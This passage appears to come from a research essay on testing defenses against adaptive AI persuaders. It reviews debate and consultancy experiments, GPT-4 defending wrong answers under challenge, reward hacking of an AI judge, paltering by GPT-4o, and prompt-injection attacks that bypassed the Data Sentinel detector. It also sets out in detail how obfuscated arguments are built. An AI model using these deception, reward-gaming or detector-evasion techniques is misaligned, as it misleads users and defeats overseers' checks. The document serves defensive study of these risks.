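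At first the debaters wrote freely, and the team planned to show finished transcripts to online workers and measure their accuracy. But the debates proved unreliable even with capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team therefore set out to improve the format. If a dishonest debater won, they would work out how, change the rules to prevent it and play again. If a version worked reliably, they would attack it harder, with more debates, more difficult questions, outside attackers or a cash bounty. They let the dishonest debater choose which disputed point the next round would cover, to avoid making the test too easy.

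Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list problems they ran into and the rules they introduced in response.

| What the dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer the debate away from weak points | Debaters state short claims, and each new round covers one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together give a false impression | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
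| Switch between meanings of an ambiguous phrase | Cross-examination |
| Return to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Claim too much certainty | Scores reward accurate probabilities |

The last change is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score instead gives each debater $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Their average scores are then

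$$0.98\ln 0.98 + 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx -0.098$$

for the honest debater and

$$0.98\ln 0.9999 + 0.02\ln 0.0001 \approx -0.184$$

for the dishonest one. Higher is better, so exaggeration no longer pays.

Ambiguity was harder to counter. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the trapped air, and that increase doesn't make the water spill over. The debater could include or exclude the air to suit the objection, and the honest side had too little space to explain the trick to the judge.

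Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids the attack. Whichever meaning it picks, the honest debater can attack the step that this meaning makes false. If several copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy, but for people, the team proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

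This defense stops the persuader from adjusting its story to the conversation, whereas most of the human defenses described so far ask the judge to be more alert. Barnes and colleagues found that it helped in several practical examples, though they expected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

### Errors that neither side can find

One tactic, the obfuscated argument, did defeat the new rules. It is a long argument with a few errors that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the reasoning fails.

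Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim $F$. The debater picks some statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts both

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

where the second means "if $A$, then $F$". Together they would prove $F$, so they can't both be true. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, which means that exactly one of the two is false. Nobody can tell which without knowing whether $A$ is true.

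If the honest debater challenges either statement, call it $S$, the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement $B$ and defends $S$ with

$$B \Rightarrow S \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow S) \Rightarrow S$$

Both of these statements are true if $S$ is true, and exactly one is true if $S$ is false. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of statements but still leaves only one false statement. After ten rounds, a judge who checks 100 of the 1,024 statements at random has less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

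The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. A dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere, which is the same claim an honest debater has to make about an obfuscated one. Checking a few steps is unlikely to tell the two arguments apart, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also correct.

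The same method works with real arguments. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. They assert the claim, use it to support their answer, and repeat. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so they may have overestimated how hard the errors are to find. They had no solution, and they thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be more useful than further experiments with people.

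Of the tests on people described here, this work comes closest to what Athalye and colleagues asked of tests on classifiers. The attackers knew the rules and got to attack again after every change. But much of the testing was internal, and Barnes and Christiano give examples of the tactics but no success rates. The results are therefore good evidence that these formats had weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary deceiver would exploit them.

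Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for critical-thinking prompts, which assume that a reader who examines a claim has a fair chance of finding what is wrong with it. A persuader that makes such an argument doesn't have to hide the error, because it doesn't know where the error is either.

### How often do skilled liars win?

Three later experiments measured how often judges chose the right answer when a capable advocate argued for the wrong one. All three compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge deals with a single expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer, and there is no honest opponent. In the two experiments that used questions about stories, the judge could question the expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

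Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human experts. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. They argued over two answers to a question about it, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as exact. Judges were ranked on a score:

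$$S_{\text{judge}} = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. After continuing twice, a judge who was 90% sure of the right answer scored about −0.25, while one who was 90% sure of the wrong answer scored about −3.4.

Debaters' scores depended on the probability the judge gave to their side. After every debate, all participants saw the correct answer and filled in a feedback form. A dishonest debater could therefore learn over several months which tactics worked against people using this format. The judges had the same chance, which makes the experiment more realistic than one in which only the attacker improves.

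*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but replaced the human experts with GPT-4 Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy of GPT-4 Turbo chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Like the human judges, this copy couldn't see the story. The dishonest debater was therefore a mild sort of defense-optimized persuader, because its arguments were selected to persuade a stand-in for someone using the format. Nobody revised the debaters based on how the human judges voted.

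*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19, on which people already have opinions, instead of stories. The table shows how often human judges were right in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 drafts | 88% | 78% |
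| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) | AI systems | 70.1% | 60.0% |

The first two rows understate how dangerous a lone dishonest expert is, because the consultancy figures include honest consultants. If $h$ is the judges' accuracy with honest consultants and $d$ their accuracy with dishonest ones, Michael and colleagues' result means that

$$\frac{h+d}{2} = 0.74$$

Since $h$ can't exceed 1, $d$ is at least 0.48. If judges did no better with dishonest consultants than with honest ones, $d$ is at most 0.74. Dishonest consultants therefore fooled judges between 26% and 52% of the time. The same calculation for Khan and colleagues gives 22% to 44%. Every debate had a dishonest side, so the corresponding figures for debate are 16% and 12%.

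Greater skill had opposite effects in the two formats. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a rating, as in chess. If the debater with the correct answer has a rating $\Delta$ points higher than the opponent, its predicted chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%. As the debaters became more persuasive overall, those arguing for the correct answer gained a larger lead, and judges became more accurate. When the researchers made consultants more persuasive, the dishonest ones gained more than the honest ones, and judges became less accurate. These trends come from experiments with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so people may respond differently.

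Michael and colleagues found some support for the same pattern with human judges. When GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate was no better than consultancy. With human experts, who were more skilled than GPT-4, judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This may be because better debaters miss fewer important points and better consultants obscure evidence more often. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence obscure. In another 33% of the debates they got wrong, the judge had stopped too early for anyone to answer their final reasoning.

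An honest opponent of equal skill therefore seems to protect people better than a chance to ask questions. But people who receive a deceptive message seldom have such an opponent. The story experiments also gave judges exact quotations they could trust, while readers of political claims often have no undisputed text to check. Both used either AI models well behind current ones or people whom current AI persuaders can outperform.

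In the COVID-19 experiment, judges started with opinions about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% on their first guess to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which they consulted an AI, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream beliefs about the subject, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether they were right or wrong.

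### Newer forms of debate

Prover-estimator debate is a theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, judges how likely each one is to be true. The honest side no longer has to find the error, because the estimator can rate each step as probably sound and still give the whole argument a low probability.

A format can have good incentives in theory and still fail in training, because an AI may never learn the strategy that the theory recommends. In June 2026, Guan and Hou reported this failure in *When Debate Fails*, using controlled experiments with prover-estimator games. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or on exchanges that conveyed no useful information. The result casts doubt on whether ordinary training methods teach the recommended strategy, but it doesn't disprove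 the theory.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained AI systems on mathematics problems using rewards from an AI judge. When they trained a single system, the judge's rewards kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked, then fell. The system had learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, much as Wen and colleagues' models did with humans. Training two systems to argue against each other reduced the problem. Training tests the judge harder than choosing among 16 drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, because it repeatedly changes the debaters to suit the judge.

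*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, using recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as debaters. Debate helped only when the weaker AI model acting as judge was capable enough. A similar threshold might exist for people. Barnes and Christiano found that online workers judged poorly, partly because of inattention or weak reasoning, and then accepted only those who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly.

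We can't tell from these newer results how well people would do against the same debaters, because the judges were AIs. AI judges cost little enough to use for thousands of training rounds, while a human judge would tire or learn the debaters' habits.

### When checking brings more persuasion

In consultancy, the experimenters assigned the expert a side. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, suggests that an ordinary AI assistant may defend its answers in a similar way without being told to. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, the researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

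When people questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually kept its conclusion and added more statistics. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but still reached the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims to credibility, more elaborate reasoning and attempts to build rapport. For example, it might admit an error but call it minor. Walsh reports that the model sometimes defended wrong answers.

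A person who challenges a claim tells the persuader what they doubt, so it can aim its next reply at that doubt even without knowing that the person has learned a checking procedure. Cross-examination, by contrast, hides the doubt from the copy answering the question. The researchers therefore recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticize the output, which would both keep the original persuader from answering each doubt as it arises.

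The study falls short of an adaptive test. GPT-4 had no deceptive goal. Nobody told it how the consultants would check its work, and nobody revised it after it failed to convince them. The consultants also chose for themselves whether to push back, so those who challenged the model most may have differed from the rest or received worse answers. More intense persuasion also doesn't necessarily succeed more often. To measure the harm, an experiment would have to assign some people to question the model and others to check its answers elsewhere, then compare their final decisions.

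Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, also questions whether the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending a recommendation might be reasonable. He adds that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4. The published accounts differ on how many consultants were involved. Stackpole (2026), writing for *Harvard Business Review*, gives 244. Perhaps 244 took part and only 72 tried to check the model's work, but neither account explains the difference.

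### An adversary trained on human choices

An attacker can also learn how people behave from records of what they have done. Dezfouli and two colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in a simple task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

They did this for three tasks, and the adversary succeeded in all three. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary controlled which choices paid a reward. It had to schedule the same number of rewards for each option, but it could still influence people through the timing. In the second, people had to respond to some signals and hold back on others, and the adversary tried to cause mistakes. In the third, people exchanged money with a partner.

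The method resembles attacking a classifier through a trained copy. The attack developed on the copy also worked on people, even though Jain and colleagues found that attacks often fail to transfer between language models. But simple, repeated choices are probably much easier to imitate than a person's response to an argument. The adversary influenced people through rewards, signals and money, so we can infer little from the result about deceptive text.

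The participants had no protective training or warning, so this adversary was generally optimized. To make it defense-optimized, the researchers would have had to train the imitation on the choices of people who had learned to resist. A persuader could use the same approach against an inoculation course if the persuader's operator had enough records of how the course's graduates respond to arguments.

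## Are people enough like classifiers for the lesson to apply?

The most direct way to compare people with classifiers is to show people images that attackers built to fool a neural network. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people who had to choose between two labels picked the attacker's label 52% of the time, barely more than chance. A network picked it 85.3% of the time. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks on such images fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for details such as which labels people could choose from.

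But the attackers designed these images for networks, and attacks designed for one language model often fail on another, so a fair comparison needs attacks designed for people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and they point out that camouflage and disguises fool human eyes in this way. *When AI Persuades* (2026) extends the idea to text, treating misleading explanations of an AI's answers as attacks on their readers. Whether static tests are as misleading for people as they were for models still depends on how people and models differ.

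### Can an attacker search for what works on people?

Unlike classifiers, people remember earlier attempts, answer slowly and have no gradient for an attacker to follow. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) considered it infeasible to train their adversary directly on people, so they trained it on a model that imitated people's choices. For the task with two options, they built the model from the choices of 484 people and then tested the adversary on 157 others.

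The adversary had to give both options the same number of rewards. It tended to reward its preferred option when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other option's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. People chose the preferred option 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the imitation. Most of the adversary's effect on the imitation therefore carried over to people, at least in a task this simple.

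An operator with a large audience doesn't need to reset anyone, because it can try each message on different people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for ads. The researchers collected past ads that differed only in text, trained a reward model to predict which version would get more clicks, and then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good ads.

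That is a modest gain for a company with so much data. But AdLlama was a small model, and advertisers could edit or ignore its suggestions. It was also trained on old ads and not continually updated with results from the ads it helped write.

Political campaigns search for persuasive ads by testing finished ones. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 ads that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive predicted very little, and features that seemed to help in one election didn't help in the next. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in a trial with 233 people, that an AI with only a manipulative aim could steer people as well as one that also used established psychological strategies. Persuaders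 may therefore learn more from trial and error than from theory. Researchers who write test messages also can't easily tell in advance which message a defense will handle worst.

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve and a campaign can measure them exactly, the best of 10 ads will on average be about 77% more persuasive than a typical one, and the best of 100 about 125% more. These gains are small in absolute terms, because a typical ad changed the votes of only one or two people in a hundred.

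Searching, then, seems to make persuasion perhaps twice as effective on people without a defense. Searching helped far more against defended language models, even though most of those attacks didn't use gradients either. People may be harder to search, but the gain may also be smaller because these advertisers and campaigns had no defense to get around.

When a defense has a gap, an attacker can find it very quickly. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best defended digit classifier of the time by drawing a line across each image at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to cause an error, because the defense covered only small changes to pixels. To check whether real courses have such gaps, researchers could select one set of messages by testing them on a course's graduates and another by testing them on untrained people, then compare how well the two sets work on new graduates.

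### People can learn, ask others and walk away

A classifier under test has to answer every time, while a person can stop reading, wait a day or ask a friend. Time may matter even with images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that altered images biased people's quick answers but had no significant effect on their slower ones. This doesn't prove that taking longer helps, because people may have answered quickly when they felt more confident.

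Persuasion also seems much harder in real life. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and found that contact from real campaigns almost never persuaded a meaningful number of voters in general elections. By contrast, in the large British study described earlier, one conversation with an AI moved opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Real voters can refuse to listen, and they also hear from the other side. However, a general election is an unusually hard test because most voters already favor a party, and people may pay more attention to a chatbot they have chosen to consult.

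People also don't act on everything they come to believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,272 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI and drafted a social media post about it before and after. Three of the four models raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points out of 100 when told to argue for it. The share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory rose by at most 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models argued against the theory, that share fell by 24 points. The posts were mock-ups, but the results suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

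Inoculation may lead people to seek support. Compton and colleagues describe research in which inoculated people talked more about the issue afterwards, and those who talked more were more resistant. Some of that link may arise because people committed to their view talk more. If talking does help, an experiment that tests people alone, right after the lesson, will underestimate the benefit of inoculation.

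Most of the experiments with live persuaders kept people talking for a set number of turns and then asked for a decision. They may therefore make people look easier to deceive than they are in daily life, where people can end the conversation, take time to decide or ask someone else. But an attacker can try to take these options away, for example by demanding an immediate answer or asking the person to keep the conversation secret.

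Learning also helps the attacker, because an operator can use what it learns in every later conversation, while what a person learns from being deceived mostly stays with that person and a few friends. In the hospital phishing study, more than half of the employees eventually clicked on a bad link, even though nobody was revising the messages. It would be useful to measure how much a defense gains when people can wait or consult someone, and how much of that gain remains after the persuader has had time to adjust.

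### Does having to lie hold a persuader back?

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually limit the attacker to tiny changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and couldn't find a compelling one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. A spammer also has looser limits, and may write anything that gets past the filter and still delivers the advertisement.

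A persuader is more like a spammer than an image attacker. It can write anything that leads to the false belief or harmful action without arousing too much suspicion, so it has far more options than an image attacker. But it has to defend something false, and the reader may be able to look up the facts.

Costello and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments with 3,996 people who were unsure about the conspiracy theory they discussed. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. Large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth, with belief moving at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people who heard the case against the theory and 7%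 of those who heard the case for it.

The researchers then told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Its arguments for conspiracy theories became much weaker, raising belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. In some conversations, the model stopped promoting the theory and argued against it. When it argued for the theory, its arguments had 64% of their earlier effect, apparently because it chose suggestive facts and left out context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

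Paltering makes fact-checking much less useful. Without the instruction, 22.8% of the model's checkable claims in favor of conspiracy theories were clearly false, compared with 5.9% with it. If a reader picks three claims at random and checks them perfectly, the chance of finding at least one clear falsehood is roughly

$$1-(1-0.228)^3 \approx 0.54 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1-(1-0.059)^3 \approx 0.17$$

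A persuader that expects careful readers could therefore cut its risk of being caught from about one in two to one in six by giving up about a third of its effect. Nobody here tuned the persuader to mislead with true facts, and doing so might improve its results further.

Readers don't check perfectly, either. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) encouraged some people to search online before judging recent news articles (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). In the first of five experiments, this made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true corrected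 their answer.

The fifth experiment recorded people's search results, and those who saw lower-quality results were more likely to believe the false article. Aslett and colleagues explain that unreliable publishers often repeat one another's stories and use distinctive phrases, so searching for those phrases leads to more pages with the same claim. A persuader who knows that a course teaches people to search could publish such pages in advance and use the same phrases in its message.

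Searching online doesn't always increase belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people gave misleading videos lower credibility ratings after searching (1.9, down from 2.2). They already found the videos fairly unconvincing, so the searches may mostly have confirmed their doubts. One of Aslett and colleagues' experiments also used articles about COVID-19 and found that searching increased belief in false ones, so the topic alone can't explain the different results.

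The best evidence that lying is a handicap comes from the corrections that followed Costello and colleagues' conversations. The researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its specific false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from a source that knew which claims were false, and readers on their own rarely have that help.

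Having to lie therefore makes deception somewhat less effective, but it doesn't reliably protect a diligent reader who has to check claims alone. AI companies can add some protection by building models that refuse to mislead. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 usually ignored instructions to promote the conspiracy theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. But an attacker could switch to one of the other three models, all of which usually complied.

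### Public health and security

How much the worst case matters also depends on what the defense is for. Compton and colleagues describe mostly public-health aims. They want to improve public understanding of contested science, and they hope people will pass on what they learn until a community has something like herd immunity. For these aims, the right measure is a defense's average effect on the misinformation people encounter, weighted by how many people each message reaches, so a message that defeats the defense every time hardly matters if almost nobody sees it.

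A security claim, by contrast, means that the defense protects someone from an adversary who is trying to get past it, such as a fraudster targeting a particular company's accountant. The fraudster can pick the best available message and may need to succeed only once, so worst-case robustness is the right measure, and the defense's average performance on past messages is of little use.

Gilmer and colleagues accused image researchers of confusing these purposes. Many had justified their defenses as security measures but tested them under rules that fit no real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to base the threat model on a real system or to give another reason for the work. Similarly, a psychologist can use a static test to support a claim that a game helps people with misinformation now in circulation. But to claim that the game protects people from manipulative AI,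 the psychologist needs a test in which the AI tries to overcome that protection.

A public-health problem can become a security problem. Compton and colleagues describe decades of organized campaigns to mislead the public about climate change. If a course becomes popular, an organized campaign can change its messages, which makes last year's average a poor forecast.

The defender can adapt as well. Gilmer and colleagues note that defenders have a large advantage when the attacker has to move first, because they can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Compton and colleagues compare inoculation to the annual flu shot, which contains weakened versions of the strains expected that season. The comparison works best when teachers keep updating the course. If the lessons stay the same for years, persuaders have the advantage of moving second and can adapt their arguments to what was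 taught.

### When is an imperfect defense worth having?

Spam filters are useful even though they make mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues praise one that other researchers designed to handle deliberate misspellings. Spammers could still fool it in other ways, but it stopped a trick that many of them were using at the time. Nasr and colleagues broke every language model filter they tested, but they still consider such filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

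A defense can also help by forcing attackers to use less effective methods. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that an imperfect malware detector may be worth using if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change. Fact-checking may help in this way. If it pushed a persuader from lying to paltering, the persuader would lose about a third of its effect, judging by Costello and colleagues' results with GPT-4o.

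These benefits have to outweigh the harm a defense does when nobody is attacking. Suppose it prevents $b$ mistakes per hundred deceptive encounters and causes $c$ mistakes per hundred honest ones. If a share $p$ of all encounters is deceptive, the defense reduces the total number of mistakes when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Gilmer and colleagues give an example from image research in which one defense was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure assumes a particular ten-step attack, and a stronger attack would reduce the defense's benefit and raise the threshold. Goodfellow, a co-author, argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

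The same calculation works for the AI warden described earlier, which cut manipulation by 35 points and reduced right decisions by 8.6 points when the adviser was honest. If being manipulated and missing good advice are equally bad, the warden is worth having when more than about 20% of advisers are manipulative. If an adversary halved the warden's benefit, that threshold would rise to about 33%. But if being manipulated is ten times as bad, the threshold is only about 5%, even for the weakened warden. A defense can therefore lose much of its strength under an adaptive attack and still be a good choice for high-stakes decisions.

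The calculation leaves out the risk that people may trust a defense too much. Compton and colleagues report that *Bad News* increases players' confidence, and they regard this as a benefit because confidence helps people resist persuasion. But if that confidence also led players to take advice they would otherwise have avoided, a persuader who used none of the game's six techniques could harm them more than before they played.

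Such a persuader could easily find out which techniques are taught, because the game is public and researchers describe its contents in papers that are probably in the training data of today's language models. Gilmer and colleagues repeat earlier advice that designers should assume they can keep very little secret, but that a test is too pessimistic if it gives the imagined attacker unrealistic knowledge. For a public course, it is realistic to assume that the persuader knows the syllabus, but it usually won't know who has taken the course or how much they remember. That uncertainty protects graduates only if avoiding the taught techniques makes the persuader less effective. If other techniques work just as well on everyone, the persuader can use them without knowing who has taken the course.

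Even a well-kept secret may not help much against trial and error. Data Sentinel, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, asks a language model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. The attackers got past it every time without tricking the model into revealing the word. In one example, the model was supposed to judge a text's sentiment, and the attackers wanted it to look for spam instead. Their text made spotting spam the main task and sentiment only a clue to it, and the model still passed the test. Keeping a course's syllabus private would similarly do little to stop an operator who could see which messages worked on its graduates.

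## How could a human defense be tested against an adaptive persuader?

A proper test lets the persuader learn from people who have the defense, then measures its success on people it has never encountered. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines for image classifiers, but most of the advice also applies to tests on people. They warn researchers not to follow their checklist mindlessly, since a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses fail to satisfy them all. Tests on people require even more care because they may harm the participants.

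### Setting the rules

The tester starts by writing a threat model. Someone attacking a classifier wants it to give a wrong answer, but *When AI Persuades* identifies people's reliance on the AI as the target in attacks on them. The attacker succeeds when somebody acts on bad advice.

Suppose the defense is a 15-minute course on spotting persuasion techniques. In this invented design, people read about two fictional investment funds, talk to an AI adviser and choose one. The evidence clearly favors one fund. The threat model might be:

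- **Goal:** the person chooses the worse fund.
- **Knowledge:** the whole course, including its examples and quizzes, but nothing about individual participants.
- **Permitted actions:** up to ten text messages, which may contain lies about the funds but no threats, and no posing as the researchers.
- **Budget:** 40 strategies, each tried on 50 graduates of the course.
- **Targets:** adults who took the course in the past week and can't look anything up during the conversation.

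The result applies only within these limits. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack outside the stated threat model useful research, but they don't count it as breaking the defense. They also want the threat model for any defense with a security purpose to describe a realistic attacker, so the tester can't choose limits just because the course does well under them.

The tester then gives the persuader the course. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying only attackers who are unaware of a defense. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 study of detectors to show that some detectors failed even against them. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit and asked others not to cite the study to justify testing against unaware attackers. In the invented design, the persuader gets the same information about the course in every conversation, because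 a real persuader usually wouldn't know whether the person had taken it.

Who designs the attack also matters. Carlini and colleagues point out that people who have worked hard on a defense easily convince themselves that it works, and must then try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't. A separate team offered a cash prize for beating the course would probably find it easier to try that hard.

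The test should mainly measure what people decide. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, counting flagged messages would have made the briefings look better than the dismissable warnings, but the warnings did more to change people's choices.

### Searching on one group, confirming on another

The search in the invented design uses 2,000 graduates. If a strategy's true success rate is 30%, the standard error of its measured rate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

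$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 40 such measurements is on average about 2.16 standard errors above the true value. So even if all 40 strategies were equally good, the best would look about 14 points too strong, with a success rate of 44% instead of 30%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on new people. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends a similar approach for experiments on the effects of texts. Researchers split the sample, using one part to discover which features of a text to study and the other to estimate their effects, which imitates a fresh experiment.

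Statistical corrections can reduce the number of participants needed. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) and *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offer methods for estimating the true performance of an option that was selected because it scored highest. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method depends on how much the options differ and what the experimenter wants to know. When the differences are large, the uncorrected estimate does well. But a test of a human defense needs new participants anyway, to compare the winning persuader with others, so using them to estimate its performance is the safer choice.

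The search can test some strategies on fewer than 50 people. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes an experiment that divided its first 80 participants equally among several warnings. An algorithm then assigned more participants to the warnings with the highest and lowest scores for informativeness and harm. A persuader's designers could use a similar algorithm to assign more participants to promising strategies.

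### What to compare

A good confirmation experiment includes people without the defense and people who receive honest advice. The invented design assigns 400 new people to each of these conditions:

| Adviser | Took the course | Took an unrelated lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned persuader | 400 | 400 |
| Persuader tuned on people without the course | 400 | 400 |
| Persuader that knows the course but has had no tuning | 400 | 400 |
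| Persuader tuned on graduates of the course | 400 | 400 |
| Honest adviser | 400 | 400 |

The unrelated lesson makes it less likely that any difference comes merely from taking a lesson. The honest adviser recommends the better fund, which tests whether the course makes people reject good advice. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this side effect at several settings when a defense can be more or less cautious. An AI warden, for example, could warn people at the first sign of pressure or only when the signs are strong.

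When success rates are near 35%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{400}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 points, so the margin of error is about 6.6 points either way. A change in the course's benefit is harder to measure because it involves four conditions, and its margin is about 9.3 points. The experiment could reliably show that tuning had cut a 20-point benefit to 5, but not that it had cut it to 14.

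The obvious way to measure the benefit under attack is to compare how the same tuned persuader does with and without the course, but this can be misleading. Suppose the persuader tuned on graduates succeeds with 42% of graduates and 45% of other people. The course then seems to be worth only 3 points. But somebody targeting people without the course would use the persuader tuned on them, which might succeed 55% of the time. The fairer comparison is between the best attack on each group:

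$$\max_{a \in A_B} u(a) - \max_{a \in A_B} s(a)$$

As before, $u$ is the success rate without the defense and $s$ the rate with it. Here the benefit is 13 points because the course forced the persuader to use weaker methods. This comparison is fair only if both searches have the same budget, so the design needs a second search on 2,000 people who have not taken the course.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for an AI system that answers medical questions. The defense screens text that may contain a prompt injection. One attacker knew the defense and aimed each attack at a particular step in it. Another rewrote its text up to five times in response to the system's answers. On a single model, the highest success rates were:

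| Attacker | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the defense | 49% | 14% |
| Rewrites after each answer | 84% | 35% |

The defense lowered the best attack's success rate by 49 points. But a tester who used only the informed attacker would have estimated the worst-case success rate at 14% instead of 35%. Knowing how a defense works doesn't replace trial and error, so the invented design includes both kinds of persuader.

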